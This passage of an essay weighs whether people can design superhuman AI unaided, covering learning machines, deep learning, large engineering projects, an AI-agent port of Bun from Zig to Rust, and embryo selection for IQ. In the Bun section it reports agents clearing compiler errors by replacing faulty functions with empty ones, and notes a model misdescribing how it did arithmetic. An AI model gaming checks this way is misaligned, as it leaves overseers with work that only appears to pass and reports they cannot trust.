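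A search also goes faster if small changes to a design cause small changes in how well it works, since you can then tell whether you are moving in the right direction. Ashby's example is aircraft design, where strength and lightness mostly vary smoothly, but performance can change abruptly near the speed of sound. He thought chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain because moving a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position.

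Someone still has to supply the test, but people can test for some abilities they lack. A beginner can see who has won a game of chess, and a simple program can check a proof that is far too hard for its programmer to find. For other abilities, a defender of the design-limit argument could say more plausibly that only a superhuman intelligence can recognise a superhuman design. Ashby wanted a machine that would find an economy with fewer than 100,000 people out of work, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Any statistician could check these figures, but a brutal police state might also achieve them. In the simplest version of the plan, the machine would also run thousands of trials on the real economy, which the public might not tolerate. Nobody has a quick and reliable test for good judgement about politics or ethics, so the argument keeps some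 of its force there.

### Machines that learn

Alan Turing (1950) turned to trial and error after estimating how long it would take to program a mind by hand. He guessed that a machine with about a billion binary digits of storage could pass for a person in written conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate could fill that storage in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

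As a quicker method, Turing suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be fairly short. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will help.

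Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, who might have little idea what was going on inside the machine. He thought this made it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

Turing also saw a limit on teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way of communicating, the pupil receives at most one binary digit of information from each reward or punishment. Filling a billion binary digits this way would take more than thirty years, even at one reward or punishment a second. So Turing wanted the machine to receive instructions in some kind of language as well.

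Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view. He had proposed a child machine, but the one he had experimented with had learned only a few things.

Good also expected to teach his machine like a child. He thought its designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because a neural network would mostly take care of meaning by itself if they found the right general settings through speculation, theory and experiment. They would still need a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, as he says near the start of the same paper. In his view, people would have to understand enough to set up the network, which could then learn much of the rest from experience.

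### Past the human level

Even if teaching produced a machine as intelligent as its teachers, it might not produce a more intelligent one. Chalmers therefore asks whether the method that first reaches the human level will be "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He points out that ordinary reproduction produces human-level minds but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Machine learning is more promising because, once it has produced a human-level system, researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system further.

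He considers the possibility that people's ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly the human level, and finds it implausible. For most methods, that would be an odd coincidence. It would be less odd for a machine that learned by imitating people, because its examples would run out at about that level. But AlphaZero learned without human examples, starting with only the rules of its games and playing against itself. The rules also provided a perfect test of success. Without such a test, it is harder to see how a system would get far beyond its teachers.

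Drew McDermott, in a commentary on Chalmers, objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that a small extension is enough to get past the human level, and that his argument for going further does not rely on extendible methods. Another commentator, Igor Aleksander, claimed that designing a mind more intelligent than ours would require complete knowledge of the human mind. Chalmers replied that learning and artificial evolution might take a quite different route from human intelligence, so people using them would not need such knowledge.

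When Chalmers first made this case in 2010, he believed nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for AI, so there was little to test it on.

### Deep learning as a test

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers, is a much better test than anything available to Turing or Ashby. For example, nanoGPT, a program for training language models by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has two main files of about 300 lines each. They can train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. Nobody writes the parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds, and there are about 200,000 of them for each line of code.

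This comparison is a little unfair, because the 600 lines rely on a large library of other software, but the conclusion holds even with a generous allowance for that software. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has much the same architecture and 175 billion parameters. Even if you count ten million lines of supporting software as part of its design, it has 17,500 parameters for each line. Turing's sixty workers, each typing one parameter a second around the clock, would need more than ninety years to enter them all, and they wouldn't know which values to type.

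A procedure called gradient descent finds the numbers for them. The programmers write a formula with a blank for each parameter, and the computer fills the blanks with random values. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The computer feeds the model a piece of text, and the model gives a probability to every possible next word.
2. The computer calculates a penalty, called the loss, from the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The usual formula is L = −ln p. If p was 10%, the loss is about 2.3, and if it was 20%, the loss is about 1.6.
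3. For each parameter w, the computer works out the slope ∂L/∂w, which shows how much the loss would change if w increased slightly.
4. It changes every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss, by replacing w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small number that the programmers choose.

This is close to what Ashby hoped for. The loss changes smoothly, so the computer can detect a slight improvement even in a model that is still very bad. A single test also gives it a separate hint for every parameter, the slope of the loss. If it had to nudge the parameters one at a time, each round of training a small GPT-2 would take 124 million trials. Instead, it works backwards through the layers and calculates all the slopes with a few times the computation needed for one prediction. Each slope is accurate only while the other parameters stay nearly the same, so the hints are not fully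 independent and the steps have to be small.

People have therefore built systems that they could not have specified. AlphaZero, whose parameters also came from gradient descent, plays better than its makers can. So premise 2 is false for at least some superhuman abilities, unless a "design" means a full specification, in which case premise 1 is false because people built these systems without one. Deep learning has not yet produced a system that is better than the best people at everything, so it does not prove that unaided people can build one. But the usual argument that they can't, which is that nobody could work out all the details, is now weak.

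### What is left for designers

A defender can reply that people still design these systems at a higher level, by choosing the architecture, the data and the tests, and that the right choices for a superhuman AI might be too hard for anyone with an ordinary brain. The information in a language model's parameters also has to come from its training text, much as von Neumann's constructor needed a long instruction to build a complicated machine.

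This argument is more modest than the original. Choosing an architecture and a dataset is hard, but engineers are used to problems of roughly that size, and they can also use trial and error. The main difficulty is how long each trial takes. Searching through 2<sup>20</sup> possibilities takes about 17 and a half minutes at 1,000 tests a second, but it would take nearly 2,900 years at one training run a day. Developers therefore test ideas on small models first and hope that the results carry over to large ones. If the results stopped carrying over, unaided researchers could get stuck, while cleverer ones might not.

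Another reply, for which there is good evidence, is that people do not really understand what they have built. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to reach its answers. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of pathways to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that it must end in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, even though the prompts were short.

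To make models easier to understand, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the parameters had to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They could then pick out the few connections that did a simple job, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text in a computer program. But a model of this kind needs far more computing power to reach the same level of ability as an ordinary one, so developers who care only about ability have no reason to use this method.

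Work like this shows that people can produce a capable system years before they understand it, which weakens the design-limit argument. But it supports the claim that unaided people may be unable to build a superhuman AI they can safely rely on. That could be a good reason to augment people first, but it does not make it likely that anyone will.

Premise 3 is now doubtful as well. If building a complicated mind requires a full specification, nobody will improve a human brain very far. If trial and error is enough, AI developers can use it too, and their trials are quicker. The argument requires augmentation that is easy to develop but powerful enough to let people design an AI they otherwise couldn't. The best candidate may be better software, much of which is already AI.

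### Who does the building

The writer Magnus Vinding objects in *When Machines Improve Machines* that a new machine is the work of a large system of people and tools, and ultimately of the whole economy, rather than of a single mind. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who gives the example of the chip maker Intel. Large teams of people and computers at Intel design each new processor, and the new processors then make the design computers faster. In Naam's view, such a company is already a superhuman intelligence that improves itself, and its growth has slowed as it has become larger.

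Vinding makes a similar point about AlphaZero. It amazed people by going from knowing only the rules of chess to beating the best chess programs within a day, but it relied on hardware that had taken decades to develop and an algorithm that many people had spent years on. It was also less of a leap than it seemed. In a hundred games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, it won 28 and drew 72, and one of Stockfish's developers complained that the version it played was a year old and not running on the best hardware.

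This makes premise 2 harder to defend, because no single person could design a jumbo jet either. To reach the conclusion, a defender has to show that designing a superhuman AI is beyond all the world's engineers working together with all their tools. There are limits to how well people can divide up a design, but they still allow for much more complex designs than one person could manage.

Vinding's point is also a problem for Good, because a machine that designs machines better than any person may still do it worse than the economy that built it. Such a machine would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion on its own. Vinding argues that even if there were a million times as many software designers, they would soon have to wait for hardware and energy. If he is right, progress after the first superhuman AI may be slower than Good expected, but that would not stop people with ordinary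 brains from building the first one.

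## What large engineering projects show about the limits of human design

If engineers working together were close to the limit of what they can design, progress in their most complicated products should slow down. In 1993 Vinge described how this might look in a future where no singularity happens, perhaps because single nerve cells do far more computing than people believe, or because machines can't think at all. Computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work needed for further improvements. They would still have some very powerful machines and might think of the period as a golden age, but nothing would ever "wake up" and progress would end.

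### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge later placed the bottleneck in software rather than hardware. In April 2005 he imagined programmers discovering that they "can't manage complexity above a certain limit". He also gave a half-joking law, which he repeated that September, that the effectiveness of software grows at best with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. The base-10 logarithm of a million is 6 and that of a billion is 9, so a computer that performed a billion operations a second instead of a million would be a thousand times more powerful, but its software would be at most one and a half times as effective.

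*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes a scenario in which people never work out how to "do the software". Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until some fail so badly that their sponsors have to abandon them. For example, a bug in a fully automatic air traffic control system could send a dozen aircraft to the same point, whereas human controllers occasionally let two collide. Customers then stop wanting faster hardware that nobody can use, and manufacturers stop hurrying to make it. Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, ends although nobody has reached a physical barrier. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly for lack of new computers. Simple, regular products such as data storage keep improving the longest.

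Vinge called a period in which AI and general-purpose nanotechnology both fail to appear the "Age of Failed Dreams". In his scenario, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are still asking in 2040 where the singularity is. He still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. But a world like this would be strong evidence for the design-limit argument, since neither technology would advance until somebody found a way to improve the human designers.

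### Chip design since 1993

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had 3.1 million transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, from 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two connected pieces of silicon. That is about 67,000 times as many, or sixteen doublings in 31 years, which is almost exactly the pace of Moore's Law.

One curve, processor clock speed, did flatten at about the time Vinge gave. The first Pentiums ran at up to 66 million cycles a second, and by the end of 2004 Intel was selling processors that ran at 3.8 billion. The fastest desktop processors now run at only about 6 billion. But the cause was heat, a physical barrier, rather than a shortage of design ability. Designers got round it by putting several processors on each chip, though programmers then had the awkward job of dividing their programs among them.

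Chip design has become far more automated. In 1993 an engineer could already describe a circuit in something like a programming language and have software turn the description into logic gates. Since then, programs have taken over more of placing the gates, routing the wires and checking the result. The semiconductor industry's 2005 roadmap estimated that a chip for a handheld device cost about $20 million to design, and would have cost roughly $900 million with 1993 methods. These figures come from a model of how much each new tool helps, not from measurements. Even a much smaller saving would reflect the kind of automation Vinge thought might never arrive.

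Progress has still come to require more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth in the number of transistors on a chip with the research effort behind it, measured as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. The growth stayed at about 35% a year, but by 2014 sustaining it took 18 times as much effort as in the early 1970s. They also found declines in research productivity in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole. So far people have been willing to put in the extra effort. But the number of researchers can't grow 18-fold every forty years forever, so keeping up the pace would eventually take better researchers, human or otherwise.

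For decades after 1993, people with ordinary brains kept improving computer chips, one of the most complicated products in existence, though they needed better software and more colleagues. Vinge predicted that hardware would stall if a singularity were impossible, but this continued progress doesn't prove that one is possible. Chip design turned out to need only narrow tools, which could have done the same job in a world where machines never think.

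### Why large teams slow down

Adding people to a project doesn't always help. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained why in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Ten people can pick a field of cotton in a tenth of the time one person needs because they don't have to talk to one another, but programmers have to. If each person's work affects everyone else's, a team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who need to talk. That is 45 pairs for 10 people and 1,225 for 50, so a team five times as large has about 27 times as much coordinating to do.

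New people also need training, and only those who are already busy can train them. In Brooks's example, three programmers have four months to finish a job, but the first month's work takes them two months, so their manager adds two more people. One of the original three spends a month teaching the newcomers, and the group has to divide the work again among five. By the end of the third month, the project is as late as if nobody had joined it. This is the reasoning behind Brooks's Law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though Brooks admitted that he was "oversimplifying outrageously".

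The formula for pairs gives a worst case. More than a thousand people worked on OS/360 at its peak, which makes about half a million pairs, and they could not have finished if every pair had needed to talk. IBM did deliver the system, though late and far over budget.

About a decade later, Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, asked how much programmers could gain from better tools. Borrowing a distinction from Aristotle, he divided programming into essential work, which is working out what the parts of a program should be and how they should fit together, and accidental work, which is expressing this in a form that a computer can run. If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental, a perfect tool that eliminates it raises productivity by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). When half the work is accidental, the perfect tool only doubles productivity. A tenfold gain would require nine-tenths of the work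 to be accidental, and Brooks doubted that this was still true, because modern programming languages had already removed so much accidental work.

Brooks therefore expected no single development, including AI, to produce a tenfold improvement within ten years, though he thought steady work on many improvements at once should do so. He also argued that software would always be hard, because no two parts of a program are alike and much of its complexity comes from having to fit systems that other people designed for their own reasons. But he did not say how large a program would be too large for people to build.

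### A program that nobody could test

David Parnas came closer to claiming that a particular program was beyond human ability. In 1985 the US government was planning the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Parnas, who had consulted on defence projects for years, sat on a panel that advised the project on computing, and resigned on 28 June. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, eight short essays that he submitted with his resignation letter, explains why he thought nobody would be able to trust the software. He thought the engineering goals were far out of reach and raised no political objection, as the blog Wordyard (2007) points out.

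Besides being large, the software would have to tell missiles from decoys that an enemy had designed to fool it, so its programmers could not know in advance what it would encounter. It would also have to run on a network of computers under attack. Large programs usually become reliable only after people have used them and found the errors. Nobody could test this one under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.

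The AI pioneer John McCarthy disagreed. In *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), he recalled telling a press conference that no principle of computer science implies that programs for a particular task "cannot be written and debugged". The two sides also held a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Bowyer (2002) recommends as teaching material. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum argued against the software, while Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel that Parnas had left, argued for it. Cohen's panel thought the software could be written if the designers split the system into parts that needed little coordination.

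McCarthy and Parnas could both be right, because a program can work perfectly even if nobody has good reason to trust it. The United States never built the system, so we don't know whether it would have worked. The obstacle was a lack of tests and of facts about the enemy. A more intelligent programmer would not have known what the decoys looked like either, so augmentation would have helped less here than with a problem that was merely complicated.

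### How teams exceed a single mind

The panel's remedy was an old one. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon (1962) had already examined why complex systems so often consist of smaller systems. His best-known example, summarised in the University of Colorado course notes *Chapter 8*, concerns two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each makes watches from 1,000 parts and has to stop whenever the phone rings, and anything unfinished then falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so every call sends him back to the first part. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable unit, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. He has to make 111 subassemblies, but a call destroys only the one he is working on.

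Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time a watchmaker adds a part. Hora finishes about 90% of his subassemblies on the first attempt and needs about 1,200 steps to make a watch. Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which happens about 43 times in a million attempts, so he needs about 2.3 million steps.

Dividing up the work also reduces Brooks's problem. Fifty people who all have to coordinate with each other form 1,225 pairs. If they work in ten teams of five, and one representative from each team coordinates with the other representatives, there are 145 pairs, with 10 in each team and 45 among the representatives.

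This works only if the system is nearly decomposable, Simon's term for a system whose parts affect each other weakly, but not so weakly that designers can ignore the effects. Parnas himself had shown programmers how to arrange this in a 1972 paper, which recommended that each module of a program hide the decisions its programmers were most likely to change, so that other people could use the module without knowing how it worked. Similarly, an engineer who designs a jumbo jet's landing gear has to know how heavy the aircraft is, but not how its engines burn fuel, so nobody has to understand the whole aircraft in detail. Engelbart would have counted such methods as augmentation.

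Somebody still has to find good places to divide the system, which is difficult when nobody knows what the finished product should do. In April 2005 Vinge expected that programmers could prove some future software correct and build some of it by ordinary engineering. He called a further class "Mongo Projects", very large things that people badly want but can specify only vaguely, though they are sure they will recognise success. A superhuman AI fits this description fairly well. AI developers have avoided part of the problem by building systems that learn.

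### What cost overruns measure

Large projects often go over budget, which many people cite as evidence that such projects are too complicated for the human mind. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and two colleagues (2002) examined 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Nine in ten had cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier (2011) found a similar average, 27%, across 1,471 IT projects. But one in six of those projects overran by an average of 200%, so the main danger with software seems to be the occasional extreme overrun.

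The most alarming figures come from a 1994 survey by the Standish Group, a consultancy. It reported that only 16% of software projects finished on time, on budget and with all the promised features, that organisations cancelled 31% of them, and that the average overrun was 189%. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold (2006) compared the overrun figure with other surveys, which found averages of about a third, and suspected that Standish had mainly collected stories of failure. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef (2010) criticised Standish's definition of success, which a project can meet only if it costs no more than forecast. Under that definition, a manager whose forecasts are right on average will fail about half the time, and one who doubles every forecast will look excellent.

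This second criticism applies to overruns in general, because an overrun is only the difference between a project's actual cost and its forecast cost. A $130 million bridge is 30% over budget if its promoters promised $100 million, but the same bridge would be on budget if they had promised $130 million. Flyvbjerg suspects that many promoters give low figures on purpose, since an honest figure might not win approval. An average overrun of 28% is therefore evidence about forecasting, and perhaps about honesty, more than about what people can design.

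A project that no amount of money could complete would be better evidence of a limit on human design. Some failures only appear to be of this kind. In 2005 the FBI abandoned its Virtual Case File, a computer system for managing investigations, after spending about $170 million. Its replacement, Sentinel, cost more than twice as much, but agents were using it by 2012. The task was within human ability, but the FBI had managed the first project badly.

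The samples also omit the most informative cases. Researchers can calculate a final overrun only for finished projects, and they have no data on machines that engineers considered too complex to attempt. A limit on human design could therefore exist without appearing in these figures.

### Apollo, the genome and the brain

It can be more useful to examine what the designers of a single project knew when they started. When President Kennedy proposed a moon landing in 1961, physicists had understood the necessary orbits for centuries, and it would be easy to tell whether the astronauts had returned. The work was also easy to divide. Three companies each built one stage of the Saturn V rocket, and a fourth built the lunar lander. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme at its peak, and it cost about $25 billion. Three astronauts died in a fire during a test in 1967, but the first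 landing took place two and a half years later.

The Human Genome Project was even easier to divide, because laboratories in several countries could each read their own stretches of DNA. It began in 1990 with a plan for 15 years and $3 billion, and finished in 2003, early and slightly under budget. The finished sequence covered about 92% of the genome, and other researchers didn't publish nearly all the rest until 2022. Biologists still can't say what much of the genome does. The project succeeded partly because its planners aimed only to read the genome and left the much harder job of understanding it to others.

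The Human Brain Project had a less clear goal than Apollo. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a model of the human brain could be ready within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union began to fund the project, which he had proposed. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced brain atlases and computing tools that researchers use, but no simulated human brain. Its budget was small compared with Apollo's, so money may explain part of the difference. But Apollo's engineers knew what their rocket had to do, while nobody knew which details a model of the brain must include or how to tell whether it was right.

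### The burden of knowledge and the complexity brake

Every generation of researchers also has more to learn before it can add anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) calls this the burden of knowledge. In US patent records, he found that inventors' age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors were also becoming less likely to change fields, and the average number of inventors on a patent was growing by about 17% per decade. People cope with the burden by studying longer, specialising and working in teams, and large teams then run into Brooks's problem. A drug that helped people learn twice as fast would lighten the burden, as would an AI system that had already read the literature, so Jones's findings give no reason to expect one before the other.

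Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They wrote that the more closely scientists examine a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and new theory they need to describe it, so further understanding becomes harder. They called this the complexity brake. Allen and Greaves thought that superhuman software would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think, so they did not expect a singularity by 2045, the date the inventor Ray Kurzweil had given.

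Kurzweil replied that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because the genome that guides its growth contains only about 50 million bytes of information once its repetition is compressed. Many computer programs are larger. This is a fair point about how much evolution had to specify, but a short description can still be very hard to find and understand. The genome also works inside a living cell, and the brain it produces learns for years, so much of what makes an adult mind is not in those 50 million bytes.

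Allen and Greaves seem to have been right about the brain but wrong to think that AI would have to wait for brain science. The complexity brake has therefore slowed uploading and the more ambitious kinds of brain enhancement more than AI. This counts against the view that changes to the brain will come first because AI is too complex to design.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI systems have recently begun to do large engineering jobs themselves. Bun is a program that runs and packages code in the language JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that AI agents did this in 11 days in May 2026. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At the busiest times about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude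 were working at once, and the job would have cost about $165,000 at the company's public prices. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral witness. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
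2. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each new file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections.
3. None of the new code worked yet. The agents fixed about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler had reported.
4. They ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the faults until every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

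Sixty-four agents make 2,016 pairs, but few of those pairs needed to communicate, because each agent had its own files and all of them followed the same written guide. They did get in each other's way when they shared a copy of the code. Within about two minutes of starting on the full set of files, agents were setting aside and resetting changes in that copy, and Sumner had to forbid the commands they were using. Later, some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner stopped this by changing the instructions and restarting the agents, so a person was still managing the project even though he wrote little of the code.

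The new version is in wide use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which confirms that it runs on the new version of Bun. Sumner lists 19 known cases in which the translation broke something that had worked, and his team has fixed them all. In one, a single line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added.

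Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the old tests missed many bugs in the Zig code, so they are a poor reason to trust a million unreviewed lines of new code. Kelley created Zig and has his own quarrel with Sumner, but the objection is a good one, and the 19 faults show that the tests missed some. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, though he relied on the AI reviewers for most of it. Even Kelley concedes that he had not thought the technology was ready for such a rewrite, and that Sumner managed it.

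In Brooks's terms, though, nearly all of this work was accidental. The Zig code already specified what every part of the program should do. The tests contained more than a million separate checks and were written in a third language, so they could be run on the new version as easily as on the old one. Brooks's rule of thumb for a new program allows a third of the time for planning, a sixth for writing code and half for testing. Sumner began with most of the planning done and the tests written. On a new project, an AI that only wrote the code, even instantly, would shorten Brooks's schedule by just a sixth. An AI that also found and fixed faults, as the agents did here, would save more time, but it would need some way to recognise the faults.

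Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded from the port that programming languages have become interchangeable, since Bun could probably move to almost any of them in a week or two. Until recently the choice of language was close to permanent for a program of this size, so the change greatly reduces accidental work. It is less clear how well the same agents would do without an earlier version to copy or tests to pass. Translating and designing can overlap, however. Sumner began the first version of Bun, which he wrote by hand in a year, with a line-for-line translation of part of somebody else's program.

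## How far biological enhancement and brain interfaces have come

Attempts to change the brain itself, rather than give people better tools, have got furthest in embryo selection and brain implants. Fertility companies now sell tests that rank embryos by predicted intelligence, and surgeons have implanted electrodes that let paralysed people control computers by thought.

### The arithmetic of embryo selection

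Researchers have compared the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on intelligence tests, and found many genetic variants that go with slightly higher or lower results. Each variant makes very little difference, but a computer can add them up into a single number for each embryo, called a polygenic score. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, examined what would happen if parents used such scores to choose among the embryos from in vitro fertilization (IVF). The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is roughly:

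gain ≈ i(n) × √(R²/2) × 15 IQ points

Here n is the number of embryos, and R² is the share of IQ variation between people that the score explains. The term i(n) is how far above the mean the best of n random draws from a bell curve falls on average, in standard deviations. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. R² is divided by two because embryos from the same parents have only about half the genetic variance of unrelated people.

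Suppose a couple has ten embryos and the score explains 10% of the variation in IQ. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and √(0.10/2) is 0.224, so the gain is 1.54 × 0.224 × 15, or about 5 points. Each extra embryo adds less, so the gain would be about 8 points with 100 embryos and about 11 with 1,000. A better score helps more, but it has to explain four times as much of the variation to double the gain.

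Shulman and Bostrom assumed a much better score, equivalent to an R² of 0.5, with which selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points. They still expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, with larger effects building up over several generations.

The polygenic scores of the time were far weaker. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a score that explained about 4% of the variation in IQ. They paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men at random and simulated the embryos that each pair would produce. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing from five gained about 2.5.

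These are averages, and any particular child could turn out very differently. In one example, Karavani and colleagues assumed average parents, ten embryos and a score that explained 15% of the variation. The child's expected IQ was 106, but the actual IQ could easily fall between 88 and 125, and had about a one in four chance of being below 100.

Nobody has yet followed selected embryos to adulthood, so the researchers also tested the idea on 28 large families with grown children. They used height, which is easier to predict than intelligence. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

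### Why real gains are smaller

Genetic scores for intelligence usually predict differences between siblings less well than the formula assumes. It assumes they predict these differences as well as differences between strangers, after allowing for siblings' smaller genetic variation. Suppose educated parents tend to carry a certain variant and to fill their homes with books. The variant will predict test results in the population even if it has no effect on the brain. But siblings grow up with the same books, so this part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* adds that scores work poorly for people without European ancestry, because the databases contain too few of them.

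Most couples also have fewer than ten embryos to choose from. A typical round of IVF produces about five viable ones, which reduces the gain in the example from about 5 points to about 4. Some of those will fail to implant or end in miscarriage. *PEStimate* (2026), which presents an online calculator for disease risk, was the first model to include failed implantation, and it showed that earlier estimates of the benefit were too high. Such losses would also reduce the gain in IQ. If each of ten embryos had an even chance of leading to a birth, and the parents transferred them in ranked order until one did, they would gain slightly less than 4 points.

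### What companies claimed in 2026

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American company, announced a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". As Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains, 14 points is the expected difference between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Parents without the test would not deliberately pick the worst one, so the fair comparison is with an average embryo. The company's white paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

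Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19% of the variation in ability between siblings. With an R² of 0.19, the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points for ten embryos, so the company's arithmetic is right and any doubt must be about the 19%. That figure comes from a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. People who take the test twice often get rather different results, so Nucleus adjusted the figure to estimate how well its score would predict true ability. The adjustment is standard, but it is large because the test is so noisy. Without it, the score would explain nearer 12% of the variation, and the gain would be nearer 5.5 points.

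The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more pessimistic. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he assumes, based on a large study of siblings, that an ideal polygenic score of this type could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ. That limits the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 points. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. He also thinks that ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number.

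That ceiling may be too low. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's article *Sasha Gusev* reproduces a report that the sibling study filled in missing DNA data with a method designed for unrelated people, and that correcting this makes intelligence look about as heritable as height. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* had earlier put the limit at 9 points by assuming that common variants explain a third of the variation.

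The estimates differ almost entirely because of R². The gains below come from the formula, so they can differ slightly from the published ones.

| Source of R² | R² | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, score available in 2019 | 0.043 | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Gusev, ceiling | 0.14 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus, 2026 claim | 0.19 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Branwen, ceiling | 0.33 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
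| Shulman and Bostrom, ideal score | 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

*These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes one of Nucleus's competitors, Herasight, which also screens embryos for IQ. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not yet use. A week before Nucleus announced its new model, an advertising watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately pick out the most intelligent embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. Scientists are divided, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026).

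Even if Nucleus is right, the immediate effect on science would be small. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If a group's average rose by 7 points and its spread stayed the same, the proportion would be about one in 180. Among 100,000 such children a year, the number with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 135 to about 565. The actual number of screened children is far smaller. City News Service's *Super babies?* cites an estimate of hundreds worldwide by 2025, at a cost of $50,000 to $200,000 for each round of sequencing and selection.

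### Repeated selection

The large gains in Bostrom's account come from selecting many times before anyone has a child. *Iterated embryo selection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Shulman with first describing the method in its current form in 2009. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A laboratory scores a batch of embryos and keeps the best.
2. It takes stem cells from these embryos and turns them into eggs and sperm.
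3. It combines the eggs and sperm to make a new batch of embryos.
4. It repeats the process as often as it likes, and finally transfers one embryo to a mother.

Each round would take months, and in theory a few rounds could raise a trait by several standard deviations. The gains would shrink with each round, because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on. The score would also become less accurate, because many of the variants it counts only sit near the ones that affect the trait, and the two can be separated when DNA is reshuffled as eggs and sperm form.

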